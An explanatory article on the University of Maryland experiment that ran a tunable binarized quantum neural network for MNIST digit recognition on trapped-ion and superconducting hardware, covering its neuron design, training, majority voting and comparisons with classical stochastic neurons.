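# The University of Maryland experiment that ran an image-recognition neural network on quantum computers

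## The experiment and the ideas it rests on

A quantum neural network is an artificial neural network that uses a quantum computer for part of its calculation. In July 2026, a team from the University of Maryland published an experiment with a small one that sorts images of handwritten digits into the ten classes 0 to 9. Its inner neurons are qubits, which are two-state quantum systems that give either 0 or 1 when measured. The team ran the network on trapped-ion hardware and on IBM's superconducting processors.

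The paper is *Benchmarking a Tunable Quantum Neural Network on Trapped-Ion and Superconducting Hardware* (2026), by Djamil Lakhdar-Hamina, Xingxin Liu, Richard Barney, Sarah Miller, Alaina Green, Norbert Linke and Victor Galitski. It appeared on 22 July 2026 in *Physical Review Letters* (volume 137, article 040601) as an Editors' Suggestion, a label for papers the editors recommend to a wider readership. A preprint had been public since July 2025. Barney, Lakhdar-Hamina and Galitski had described the design and tested it in simulation a few months earlier, in *Natural Quantization of Neural Networks* (2025). According to UMD Physics, the university's physics department, Galitski, a theorist, then asked Linke and Green, who build trapped-ion machines, and experts at IBM to test it on real hardware.

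Barney and colleagues wanted to see how a network's performance changes as it moves gradually from ordinary to quantum operation. They wrote that they were "not primarily concerned with creating state-of-the-art QNNs" (quantum neural networks). UMD Physics similarly says the hardware experiment aimed to find out when quantum ingredients help a network and when they harm it.

Quantum and ordinary neural networks are hard to compare fairly. Today's quantum computers are too small to hold a network as large as the ordinary ones, and a quantum design usually differs from its ordinary counterpart in other ways too, such as the training method, so a gap in performance could have several causes. The Maryland team's design, the Benchmark Quantum Neural Network (BQNN), avoids these problems with one adjustable number, the quantumness parameter *a*. At *a* = 0, the ideal network is an ordinary deterministic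 one, which always gives the same answer for the same image. Raising *a* makes some neurons' outputs partly random but leaves the layers, their sizes and the task unchanged.

The network was trained entirely on an ordinary computer, and the quantum machines only used the finished network to classify images. Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues found that a moderate amount of measurement randomness, which the designers add deliberately by raising *a*, improved recognition, but too much made it worse. On borderline images, which the deterministic network gets wrong and the network with measurement randomness gets right, the machines' results differed greatly from those of an idealised simulation. The team attributes this to physical noise, the hardware's unintended errors. The noise did not have this effect on clear images.

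The abstract of the 2025 proposal puts "quantum advantage" in quotation marks and uses it to mean only that the network made fewer errors with *a* above zero than at zero. Both figures came from an ordinary computer. The phrase usually means that a quantum computer does a task better than any practical ordinary computer. The experiment did not attempt that, although Lakhdar-Hamina told UMD Physics that machine learning may be one of the rare places to find it. Physics Magazine (2026) expected the work to help establish whether trainable models can make use of "superposition and other quantum effects". The experiment can help answer that question for superposition but not for entanglement, a joint state of several qubits that cannot be described one qubit at a time, because the network has no entanglement. The team plans to explore entanglement in a later design.

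### Neurons, layers and training

A computer stores a grey-scale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel. To recognise a digit, it must assign one of ten labels to that list. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares this to fitting a curve through data points, which involves choosing a formula with adjustable parameters and tuning them until the formula matches known examples. A neural network is such a formula, with many parameters and a structure made of layers of neurons.

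Each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the products. The total is the neuron's preactivation, *x*. A fixed rule, the activation function, then turns *x* into the neuron's activation, the value it passes on. In the Maryland network at *a* = 0, the activation is +1 if *x* is positive and −1 if *x* is negative. For example, a neuron with inputs 0.2 and 0.9 and weights 1.5 and −0.5 has a preactivation of 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15, so its activation is −1. If the first input were 0.35, *x* would be +0.075 and the activation would be +1. Researchers call this type of network binarized. Its hidden neurons, the ones between input and output, give only +1 or −1, but its weights can be any real number.

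Without the activation function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Hanada illustrates the benefit of multiple layers with "exclusive or", a rule whose output is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single neuron with a step-shaped activation function can only separate yes from no with one straight line through the plane of its two inputs. No such line correctly divides the four cases of exclusive or, but three of these neurons in two layers can compute the rule.

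The output layer of the Maryland network does not apply the sign rule. It scores each of the ten digits with a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, and the digit with the highest score is the answer. When a neuron in that hidden layer flips from +1 to −1, each digit's score changes by twice the weight connecting the neuron to that digit. The flip can change the answer if the top two scores are close, but not if one digit leads by a wide margin.

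Training sets the weights. A program typically starts from random values, runs labelled images through the network and calculates a cost, a single number that grows with the network's mistakes. Barney and colleagues used a common choice called cross-entropy. The calculation first turns the scores *s*₁, *s*₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function,

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ),

and the cost for one image is then −log *p* for the correct digit. With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cost is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The program works out which small change in each weight would lower the cost, makes those changes, and repeats the cycle many times. This procedure is gradient descent.

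After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and running the finished network on an image is called inference. Developers routinely add randomness during training because a program that always follows the same path can get stuck on a solution that is only nearly right. According to UMD Physics, randomness is not normally introduced during inference, but the Maryland team looked for a benefit from it there too.

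### The MNIST digits

The images come from MNIST, the Modified National Institute of Standards and Technology database, a 1990s collection of digits handwritten by US Census Bureau workers and high-school students. Each image is a grey-scale square of 28 by 28 pixels, stored as a list of 784 numbers, with a label giving the correct digit. There are 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The test images are kept out of training to measure performance fairly, because a network with enough parameters can memorise the right label for every training image and still fail on new ones.

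Ordinary neural networks have long read MNIST's handwritten digits almost perfectly. According to *Survey on Computational Applications of Tensor Network Simulations* (2024), a review of computing methods with roots in quantum physics, 99% accuracy on MNIST "is not challenging". LeNet-5, a network that searches for the same small patterns all over an image, reached it in 1998. Even a plain network with one hidden layer of 800 neurons gets about 98.4% right. Newer collections, such as the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST, are harder.

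A quantum network's ability to recognize MNIST digits is very little evidence of its practical value. This hardly matters for the team's purpose, because they are comparing two settings of the same network, and a familiar task with ready-made labels makes that comparison easy to run.

In the 2025 proposal, Barney and colleagues used the same 10,000 MNIST images, which they called validation images, both to compare values of *a* and to report the error rate at the best one. Hanada warns against choosing between versions of a network by their scores on the test images, because the choice then fits those particular images and the chosen version scores better on them than it would on new ones. The remedy is to choose with a third set of images, called a validation set, and keep the test set for the end. With a single parameter and so many images, the distortion is probably slight, but the reported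 error rate is likely to be a little too low.

### Qubits, rotations and measurement

An ordinary bit is always either 0 or 1. A qubit has two basic states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩, and can also be in a superposition of them, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are numbers. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and the two probabilities add up to 1. The measurement replaces the superposition with the basic state that matches the result, so a second measurement immediately afterwards gives the same result.

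A rotation is an operation that turns a qubit's state by a chosen angle θ and so sets the odds. One can picture the state as an arrow that points straight up for |0⟩ and straight down for |1⟩, with superpositions in between. A rotation by θ from state 0, about the axis that the Maryland design uses, produces cos(θ/2)|0⟩ + sin(θ/2)|1⟩. Squaring the two coefficients gives the rule

P(0) = cos²(θ/2), P(1) = sin²(θ/2).

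| Rotation from state 0 | Probability of result 0 | Probability of result 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 |

For a qubit that starts in state 1, the two probabilities swap. The experimenter sets the probabilities by choosing the angle, but cannot control an individual result unless the angle is 0° or 180°. A qubit that turns only by those two angles behaves like an ordinary bit. In the Maryland network, each neuron's preactivation helps set the angle for its qubit, and the measurement result determines the neuron's activation. A result of 0 gives +1, and a result of 1 gives −1.

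A superposition differs from a definite but unknown state, such as that of a coin that has landed out of sight. Suppose a qubit starts in state 0 and turns by 90° twice in the same direction. The turns add up to 180°, and the result is certain to be 1. If someone measures the qubit between the turns, the measurement destroys the superposition and leaves the qubit in 0 or 1 at random. The second turn then starts from that definite state, and the final result is 0 or 1 with even odds. The Maryland network measures every neuron qubit after every layer, so it uses superposition only as a source of randomness with adjustable odds.

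An ion-trap machine uses charged atoms as qubits, holds them in place with electric fields and controls them with laser light or microwaves. A superconducting machine uses small electrical circuits on a chip as qubits, cools them until they carry current without resistance and controls them with microwave pulses.

Both kinds make errors. Temperature changes, imperfect control and stray influences from the surroundings disturb qubits, and the errors accumulate from one operation to the next. *Why this 98-qubit quantum computer is a big deal* (Vicinanza, 2026) gives error rates for Helios, a very accurate trapped-ion machine from Quantinuum that was not part of the Maryland work. Helios averages about 2.5 errors per 100,000 operations on one qubit and 79 per 100,000 operations on two, roughly thirty times as many. The rotations in the Maryland network act on one qubit at a time, so the network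 avoids the more error-prone two-qubit operations.

Physical noise and measurement randomness can both make a neuron give the less likely of its two values, −1 and +1. When *a* is above zero, nobody can tell from a single shot, which is one complete run of the network on one image, which of the two was responsible. The team had to repeat shots and compare each digit's frequency with its probability on an error-free machine. At *a* = 0 the ideal network is deterministic, so any variation between shots of the same image must come from the hardware.

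## How a qubit acts as a neuron

In the ordinary binarized network, a hidden neuron outputs only the sign of its preactivation, sgn(*x*). Preactivations of 0.01 and 10 both give +1, although a slightly different pen stroke might have made the first one negative and changed the output to −1.

The qubit neuron uses the size of *x* as well as its sign. When *x* is far from zero, the neuron gives the same result as the sign rule. When *x* is close to zero, the result is random but more likely to match the sign of *x*.

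### From preactivation to rotation angle

Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues replace each hidden neuron with a qubit, and the sign rule with a rotation followed by a measurement. The weighted sums stay on an ordinary processor. One neuron's calculation has five steps:

1. The processor computes the preactivation *x*.
2. It squashes *x* into the range from −1 to +1 with the function φₐ(*x*), which equals *x*/*a* when |*x*| is below *a* and sgn(*x*) otherwise.
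3. It converts the squashed value into an angle θ. In the first hidden layer, θ = (π/2)[1 − φₐ(*x*)]. In every later layer, θ = (π/2)[*d* − φₐ(*x*)], where *d* is the result, +1 or −1, that the same qubit gave in the layer before.
4. The quantum computer turns the qubit by θ.
5. It measures the qubit. A result of 0 becomes the activation +1 and a result of 1 becomes −1, and the processor uses these values to compute the preactivations of the next layer.

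The function φₐ rises in a straight line from −1 at *x* = −*a* to +1 at *x* = *a* and is constant on either side. The angles are in radians, so π/2 is 90°. After the last hidden layer, the processor computes the scores for the ten digits from the measured activations, as it does in the ordinary network.

Each hidden layer reuses the same row of qubits. In the hardware experiment, each layer has 16 neurons, so 16 qubits are enough for all three layers. The team points out that even a single qubit could act as every neuron, one after another, because each rotation involves only one qubit.

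### The probability of +1

The earlier picture of a qubit's state as an arrow makes the angle formula easier to follow. The chance of measuring 0 depends only on how far the arrow leans from straight up, its direction for state 0. The purpose of the rotation is to leave the arrow at a lean of

*T* = 90° × [1 − φₐ(*x*)].

The lean is 0° for φₐ = 1, 90° for φₐ = 0 and 180° for φₐ = −1.

In the first hidden layer, every qubit starts in state 0, so the machine turns it by *T*. In later layers, the previous measurement leaves the arrow pointing either up or down. If it points up, the previous result was +1, and the formula with *d* = 1 again gives a turn of *T*. If it points down, the arrow already leans by 180°, so the formula with *d* = −1 gives *T* − 180°, a turn in the opposite direction that brings the arrow to the same lean *T*. The angle formula includes the previous result so that the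 arrow's starting direction doesn't affect the qubit's next result.

The rule P(0) = cos²(*T*/2) then gives the neuron's chance of passing on +1. Since cos²(*T*/2) = ½(1 + cos *T*), and the cosine of 90° minus an angle is the sine of that angle,

P(+1) = ½[1 + sin(πφₐ(*x*)/2)].

A qubit that starts in state 1 follows the same formula. The chance of measuring 0 is then sin²(θ/2) = ½(1 − cos θ), with θ = −(π/2)[1 + φₐ(*x*)]. The cosine of that angle is −sin(πφₐ(*x*)/2), so the probability is ½[1 + sin(πφₐ(*x*)/2)]. The same formula therefore applies in every layer, and the previous result matters only through its contribution to *x*. A machine that resets its qubits to 0 before each layer could use the first-layer angle throughout and get the same statistics.

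With *a* = 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| Preactivation *x* | φₐ(*x*) | Turn if the previous result was +1 | Turn if it was −1 | Probability of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0° | −180° | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 54° | −126° | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0 | 90° | −90° | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | −0.2 | 108° | −72° | 0.35 |
| −0.7 | −1 | 180° | 0° | 0 |

For a preactivation of *x* = 0.2, the squashed value is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The sine of 0.4 × 90° = 36° is 0.588, so the probability of +1 is (1 + 0.588)/2 ≈ 0.79. The qubit neuron therefore gives −1 about one time in five, while an ordinary binarized neuron with the same preactivation always gives +1. At *x* = 0.6, the preactivation lies outside the ramp, so the qubit neuron also always gives +1.

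Randomness in one layer changes the preactivations in the next. For example, a first layer might contain neuron A, with *x* = 0.2, and neuron B, with *x* = 0.6, and a second-layer neuron might give A a weight of 0.3 and B a weight of −0.1. At *a* = 0, both A and B give +1, so the second-layer preactivation is 0.2 and that neuron gives +1 every time. At *a* = 0.5, B still always gives +1, but A does so with probability 0.79. When A gives +1, the second-layer preactivation is still 0.2, and that neuron gives +1 with probability 0.79. When A gives −1, the preactivation drops to −0.4 and the probability of +1 falls to 0.02. Overall, the second-layer neuron gives +1 in about 64% of shots. It disagrees with the deterministic network more often than A does because its preactivation depends on A's random result and its own result is also random.

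The effect of *a* depends on the size of the preactivations, because the formula contains only the ratio *x*/*a*. Doubling both *a* and every weight leading into the hidden neurons would change nothing. The same setting, such as *a* = 0.5, can therefore make many neurons random in one trained network and few in another.

### The two limits, and what happens to the recognition rate

At *a* = 0 the ramp has no width, and φₐ becomes the sign function. Every turn is then 0° or ±180°, so each qubit is in state 0 or state 1 when the machine measures it. On an error-free machine, the results exactly match the activations of the ordinary binarized network, so any trained binarized network of this kind can serve as the reference for its quantum version.

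As *a* grows, the ramp becomes flatter and more preactivations fall on it. For a very large *a*, the chance of +1 is close to ½ + π*x*/(4*a*). At *a* = 100, a neuron with *x* = 0.2 gives +1 with a probability of 0.502. In the limit, every neuron gives +1 with a probability of ½ regardless of its input, so the activations contain no information about the image.

Citing the angle formula, Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues write that classification becomes uniformly random in this limit and the recognition rate converges to 0.1. They are discussing the rate for one particular image, and the claim doesn't follow for a single image. The angle formula makes the activations uniformly random, but the network converts them into a digit using fixed output weights, which can favour some digits over others.

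A toy network with two neurons in its last hidden layer and three possible labels shows how random neurons can favor some labels over others. Label A has output weights 1 and 0.5, label B has −1 and −0.2, and label C has 0.1 and −0.3. A scores highest whenever the first neuron outputs +1, and B whenever it outputs −1, whatever the second neuron outputs. If both neurons act as fair coins, the network picks A half the time, B half the time and C never, so its recognition rate is 50% for images of A or B and 0% for images of C.

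The 16 neurons in the last hidden layer of the Maryland network have 65,536 possible patterns of +1 and −1. At very large *a*, all the patterns are equally likely for every image, so the chance that the network answers "7", for example, is the share of patterns that give 7 the highest score. Ignoring ties, the ten digits' shares add up to 1, so the average recognition rate is exactly 10% over a set with equally many images of each digit. The rate for a single image is its digit's share, which depends on the output weights and could be well above or below 10%. A single image's rate levelling off at 5% or 20% at very large *a* would therefore not by itself indicate a hardware fault.

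### An ordinary random number can do the same job

An ideal qubit contributes only a result of +1 or −1 to this network, each with a known probability. An ordinary computer can do the same. It calculates P(+1) from the preactivation, draws a random number uniformly between 0 and 1, and passes on +1 if the number is below P(+1) and −1 otherwise.

Replacing every qubit with such a coin leaves the statistics of the whole network unchanged. In the first layer, the coins have the same probabilities as the qubits, and in both cases the results are independent of one another, so any given pattern of results is equally likely in the two networks. That pattern fixes the preactivations of the second layer, so the second-layer probabilities also match, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. No quantum state passes between layers, because the measurements destroy every superposition before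 the next layer begins. Someone who saw only the images, the results and the answers could not tell an ideal quantum machine from the coin version, however many shots they collected.

Barney and colleagues could simulate hidden layers of 512 neurons on an ordinary computer because the simulation needed only one probability and one random number per neuron. Tracking a general entangled state of 512 qubits would have been infeasible.

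An ordinary program usually produces pseudo-random numbers, which follow a fixed rule from a starting value, so anyone who knows both can predict them. According to standard quantum theory, nobody can predict the result of measuring a superposition. That difference matters in cryptography, but digit recognition only needs numbers with the right frequencies and no harmful patterns. Any gain in recognition that the ideal network gets from measurement randomness would also appear with coin flips, so the gain comes from "quantum effects" only in the sense that a quantum measurement supplied the random numbers.

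### Earlier neurons with random outputs

Researchers used neurons of this type in machine learning long before the Maryland design. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, studied neurons that output 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) and 0 otherwise, and they too expressed the choice as a comparison with a uniform random number. They called the general idea "very old" and traced one major family of methods to the Boltzmann machine of 1984, a network whose neurons switch on and off at random with odds that depend on their neighbours. They wanted to find out how to train such neurons, partly so that a large network could switch off the parts it did not need for a given input.

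The closest non-quantum counterpart to the Maryland neuron is in *Binarized Neural Networks* (Hubara, Soudry and El-Yaniv, 2016). That neuron outputs +1 or −1, and its probability of outputting +1 is ½[1 + φₐ(*x*)] with *a* = 1. It differs from the qubit neuron only in its fixed ramp width, *a*, and its lack of a sine. With the same *a*, the two probabilities differ by at most about 0.11. For *x* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.5, the straight-line rule gives 0.70 and the qubit gives 0.79. This gap comes from how the Maryland team chose to convert preactivations into angles. If the qubit's lean were instead the angle whose cosine is φₐ(*x*), its probability would follow the straight line exactly.

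Hubara and colleagues used the random version during training and went back to the plain sign rule for testing. In a related paper with the same main title, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) call the random version "more appealing" but harder to build, because the hardware has to generate random bits. They mostly used the sign rule, with random activations only during training in some experiments. Their networks misclassified only about 1% of the MNIST test images, even though the weights were also restricted to +1 and −1. Two-valued neurons evidently don't reduce accuracy much on this task if there are enough of them. One of these networks had three hidden layers of 4,096 neurons each.

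Other researchers have designed hardware in which the device itself generates the random bit. In *p-Bits for Probabilistic Spin Logic*, Camsari, Sutton and Datta (2018) proposed the probabilistic bit, or p-bit, as an intermediate between an ordinary bit and a qubit. It is always either 0 or 1 but keeps switching between them, and an input signal changes the probability of each. One design uses a tiny magnet with two preferred directions separated by an energy barrier. A high barrier can hold the magnet in one direction for about ten years, as a memory chip requires. With almost no barrier, heat flips the magnet in less than a nanosecond. A transistor connected in series lets an input voltage adjust how often the output is high or low. The device works at room temperature, and *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) credits Borders and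 colleagues with an experimental demonstration of it.

For an input *x*, a p-bit's chance of giving +1 is ½[1 + tanh(*x*)], where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. This is Bengio and colleagues' curve with the input doubled. A p-bit's result is never certain, even for a strong input. With an input of 2, it still gives −1 about 2% of the time. The sine in the qubit formula also produces an S-shape, but the result becomes certain once |*x*| reaches *a*, so the Maryland rule confines the randomness to neurons with small preactivations.

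Camsari and colleagues noted that ordinary digital circuits can also act as p-bits, though they take more chip area and power. Aadit, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, built a machine this way from 18 linked programmable chips. It has a million p-bits and makes a trillion random updates per second, while one shot of the Maryland network needs 48. The p-bit machine searches for low-energy arrangements of interacting magnets and does not classify images, so its speed is not evidence about digit recognition, but it shows how easy tunable random bits have become to produce.

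The p-bit machine gets its random numbers from shift registers, simple circuits that produce pseudo-random bits. To check the results, Aadit and colleagues ran the same searches on a graphics processor with a different generator and more precise arithmetic. In one comparison, using a smaller machine with about 50,000 p-bits, they measured how quickly the remaining error shrank during the search. The exponent describing that decline was 0.264 on the p-bit machine and 0.269 on the graphics processor. They attribute the gap of about 2% to the random-number generator and the arithmetic together. The generator's quality may therefore matter slightly in some tasks, but there is no sign that the generator has to be quantum.

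Light is another physical source of randomness. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an optical network that also reads MNIST digits, described in *Quantum-limited stochastic optical neural networks operating at a few quanta per activation*. Its hidden neurons are detectors sensitive to single photons, the smallest units of light. An optical device computes the weighted sums, and the brightness of the light reaching each detector represents the preactivation. The light is so dim that only about one photon arrives on average, and the detector either clicks or does not. If the average number of photons is λ, the chance of a click is 1 − e^(−λ), which is 0.63 for λ = 1 and 0.95 for λ = 3.

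An ordinary computer trained the optical network, as in the Maryland work. With 400 hidden neurons and five readings of each, the network identified about 98% of the digits. In simulation, a single reading per neuron gave about 97%. The team averaged each neuron's readings and passed on the average, whereas a Maryland neuron passes on a single +1 or −1 in every shot.

The clicks are random because light arrives in separate photons, so this network also gets its randomness from quantum physics. But it used no qubits, and its light was in a classical state, which needs none of the special preparation that quantum computing requires. The Maryland team introduces measurement randomness deliberately to study its effects, whereas Ma and colleagues (2023) wanted dim light because it could save energy, and accepted the randomness as an unavoidable side effect. In the first version of their paper,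 they contrasted their work with devices that researchers make noisy on purpose.

### Why the team used qubits all the same

Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues list four advantages of their design. The experimenter can move smoothly between the ordinary and the quantum setting. The circuit is simple enough to run on any working quantum computer. At *a* = 0 it reproduces a binarized network, so any standard dataset can be used for the comparison. It can also be extended to more complex designs, including some that an ordinary computer could not simulate.

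A network of biased coins would also have the first and third attractions. The second matters for comparing quantum machines, and the coins are a useful baseline for that because their statistics exactly match those of an error-free machine. Only the fourth is a reason to expect that qubits might eventually do something for the network that coins can't.

Building a quantum neuron that keeps its superposition is harder, because quantum operations without measurement are linear, like a weighted sum, and cannot supply the activation function that makes extra layers useful. Cao, Guerreschi and Aspuru-Guzik (2017) proposed a way around this in *Quantum Neuron*. The input neurons remain qubits and control the rotation of a helper qubit. Further operations then apply an altered version of that rotation to the output qubit. The machine measures only the helper. One result means the output qubit has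 turned by the desired amount, and the other means the machine must undo a known error and try again.

Each successful round changes an angle φ into arctan(tan²φ), which pushes it away from 45°. An angle of 60° becomes about 72° and then 84°, while 30° becomes about 18° and then 6°. After enough rounds the output is close to one of two extremes, much as it is with the sign rule. Since nobody measures the input neurons, they can stay in superposition and become entangled with the output. The calculation is long, because each additional level of sharpening multiplies the average number of successive operations by roughly fourteen.

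The Maryland design avoids the difficulty by computing the ramp function on an ordinary processor and measuring every qubit in every layer. This makes it easy to run on current quantum computers, but it also allows coins to replace the qubits.

He, Liu and Wilde (2026) argue in *Canonical quantization of neurons* that any plausible quantum neuron should reduce exactly to an ordinary one in the right special case. The Maryland neuron does so at *a* = 0. The neuron that He, Liu and Wilde propose replaces the weighted sum with a quantum quantity measured on an input state. If all the terms in that quantity are compatible, meaning that one measurement can determine them all, an ordinary neuron can reproduce the results by applying its activation function to the measured inputs. Their neuron goes beyond the ordinary one only when the terms are incompatible.

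In a simulation with seven qubits, the version with incompatible terms learned its task better than the compatible version. The task favoured that version because He and colleagues had generated the target from the same kind of incompatible terms. The Maryland neuron does not reach that stage, because *a* changes the odds of each measurement but later results still depend only on earlier results and the image.

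As a first step, Barney and colleagues simulated a variant that uses weak measurements, which disturb a neuron's superposition without fully destroying it. They were already working on designs that entangle the neuron qubits with one another. In the larger networks that Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues have in mind, the machine would measure only some of the qubits between layers. The results would still set the operations in the next layer, while the unmeasured qubits would carry a joint quantum state forward. Tossing a separate coin for each neuron would then generally not reproduce the network's statistics.

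## How the network was trained and how repeated runs are combined

Barney's doctoral thesis, *Spin Glass Theory and Its Applications to Learning* (2025), reproduces both Maryland papers and lists the training for the simulations and the hardware experiment among his own contributions. The training used gradient descent, with one change that was needed because the neurons take only two values.

### A gradient for the sign rule

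Gradient descent adjusts each weight using the slope of the cost, which is how fast the cost rises or falls when the weight changes slightly. For a weight leading into a hidden neuron, the slope is the product of three rates: how fast the cost changes with the neuron's activation, how fast the activation changes with the preactivation *x*, and how fast *x* changes with the weight.

The sign rule makes the middle factor useless because the activation's slope is zero everywhere except at *x* = 0, where the activation jumps and the slope is undefined. For example, if *x* moves from −0.15 to −0.14, the activation stays at −1. Ordinary gradient descent would therefore improve only the output weights and leave the weights into the hidden neurons at their random starting values. Measurement randomness does not help, because each result is still either +1 or −1.

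Barney and colleagues avoided this problem with the clipped straight-through estimator. The program uses the real activations in the forward pass, when it runs an image through the network and calculates the cost function. In the backward pass, when it calculates the slopes, it replaces the activation function with a clipped line that equals *x* between −1 and +1 and sgn(*x*) outside that range. The line's slope is 1 inside the range and 0 outside. It has the same shape as φₐ with *a* = 1, and the program uses it whatever the value of *a* in the forward pass.

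The neuron from the earlier example, with inputs 0.2 and 0.9 and weights 1.5 and −0.5, has *x* = −0.15 and an activation of −1. Suppose it is the only hidden neuron, there are just two labels, A and B, and the output weights are 0.8 for A and −0.4 for B. If the image is an A, one update goes as follows:

1. The scores are −0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. Softmax gives A a probability of 0.23, so the cost is 1.46.
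2. With softmax and cross-entropy, the slope of the cost with respect to a label's score is the label's probability, minus 1 if the label is correct. That gives −0.77 for A and 0.77 for B. The slope with respect to the activation is 0.8 × (−0.77) + (−0.4) × 0.77 = −0.92, so a higher activation would lower the cost.
3. The sign rule's true slope is 0, which would end the update here. Since *x* is between −1 and +1, the program uses a slope of 1 instead and carries the −0.92 over to *x*.
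4. Multiplying by the inputs gives slopes of −0.18 and −0.83 for the two weights. With a learning rate of 0.01, the program moves each weight by 1% of its slope in the opposite direction, to 1.502 and −0.492.

The new preactivation, *x* = −0.142, is closer to zero, but the neuron still gives −1. If the output weights stay fixed, the twentieth such update takes *x* above zero, which flips the neuron to +1 and drops the cost from 1.46 to 0.26 in one jump. Barney and colleagues also used momentum, which adds 90% of the previous step to each new one. Steps in the same direction then build up, and the neuron flips after seven updates.

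After the flip, further updates push *x* up until it reaches 1, where the clipped line becomes flat. A drawback of the flat parts is that if the neuron had started at *x* = −3, this image would not have changed its incoming weights, even though the neuron's output was wrong.

Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch between the two passes makes the slopes inaccurate, but write that the method trains the network effectively in practice. Other networks with two-valued parts need similar approximations, as Kiemes (2026) notes in a study of binary and ternary networks. But Barney reports that the method was ineffective once the circuit included two-qubit operations with a real effect, so the team's planned network with entangled neurons will need a different training method.

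### Majority voting

When *a* is above zero, two shots of the same image can give different digits. The team therefore runs several shots and takes the most frequent digit as the answer.

If the right digit has only one rival and the shots are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance that the vote is correct:

| Chance of the right digit in one shot | Chance that a 5-shot vote is right | Chance that a 15-shot vote is right |
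|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.996 |
| 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Voting over repeated shots favors whichever digit is most likely on each shot. With two possible digits, a 60% chance of getting the right one per shot becomes 79% over 15 shots, but a 40% chance falls to 21%. With ten possible digits, the right one can win with fewer than half the shots. If it comes up in 40% of them and three wrong digits come up in 20% each, a long enough vote will almost always pick the right one.

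An even number of shots can end in a tie. If there are only two possible labels and a coin toss breaks ties, a vote over ten shots is exactly as reliable as a vote over nine.

Voting also changes what a recognition rate means. If the network classifies an image correctly in 60% of shots, the image's recognition rate over shots is 60%, but a test that takes one vote per image will probably count it as fully correct. Voting makes no difference on an error-free machine at *a* = 0.

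### The 2025 simulations

Barney and colleagues tested the design on a much larger network than the one that later ran on hardware. It had 784 inputs (one per pixel), three hidden layers of 512 neurons each, and ten output scores, for a total of about 930,000 weights. They trained it on only 5,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images, for 500 epochs (complete passes through those 5,000 images). Each update used a batch of 64 images, so training took roughly 39,000 updates. They trained the network separately at each value of *a* and measured its error rate on 10,000 other images, classifying each by a 15-shot vote.

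The network had about 186 weights per training image, more than enough to memorise its examples. At *a* = 0, its error rate soon fell to almost zero on the training images but levelled off clearly higher on the other images, a pattern known as overfitting.

Moderate values of *a* reduced the problem. The lowest error rate was 4.72%, at *a* ≈ 0.316. At larger values the error rate rose again, until the network did worse than the deterministic version. Barney and colleagues plot the deterministic network's error rate but don't give the number, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The graph's scale stops short of 10%, so the deterministic error rate is between 4.72% and 10%. They also don't say how much the results vary when training starts from different random weights. With 10,000 images, the random choice of images alone would typically shift an error rate near 5% by about 0.2 percentage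 points.

Barney and colleagues obtained this lower error rate, which they call a "quantum advantage" in their abstract, on a training set small enough to make overfitting severe. More data is usually the first remedy for overfitting, and another 55,000 labelled images were available. The researchers do not report whether measurement randomness still helps with the full set.

The researchers tested how many shots the vote needs, using a network trained at *a* = 0.5. A few shots were enough to beat the same weights run deterministically, and the gains levelled off at around ten. This would be expected if, for most images, one digit is clearly more likely than the rest. A few shots are enough to identify that digit, whereas images with two nearly equal candidates need far more than ten. If the most likely digit is wrong, extra shots only make the vote more likely to choose it.

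The voting network also uses more computation, since it runs 15 times for each image while the deterministic one runs once. Developers often use extra computation to run several separately trained ordinary networks and combine their votes. The simulations did not compare the voting network with this approach.

### Weak measurements

Barney and colleagues also simulated a version that spreads the randomness equally over all neurons, not just those with small preactivations. It keeps *a* at 0 and gives each neuron a helper qubit, which starts in an equal superposition. A two-qubit rotation of adjustable strength *g* links the neuron to its helper. The machine then measures only the helper, and the result becomes the neuron's activation.

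At *g* = π/2, or 90°, the helper's result always matches the neuron's state, so the network is deterministic. At *g* = 0, the neuron doesn't affect the helper, and the helper's two possible results are equally likely. Between these values, according to Barney and colleagues, each activation has a probability of ½(1 − sin *g*) of differing from its deterministic value.

When a neuron is in a superposition, this procedure entangles it with the helper. Measuring the helper is then a weak measurement, which leaves part of the superposition intact. Barney and colleagues count this as an advantage over the main design. At *a* = 0, however, each neuron qubit is always in state 0 or state 1, so there is no superposition to preserve, and their formula for the joint state shows no entanglement. The helper is then an unreliable readout of an ordinary bit, and coin tosses could produce the same errors.

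The lowest error rate in this version was 5.29%, at *g* = 5π/19, where about 13% of activations are wrong. Barney and colleagues suggest that this version did slightly worse than the main design because it also disturbs neurons with large preactivations, though the difference may not be significant. As *g* fell below roughly π/8, where about 31% of activations are wrong, the network soon lost all ability to learn. The abstract calls this collapse a "quantum transition", but an ordinary network with the same random errors should collapse in the same way.

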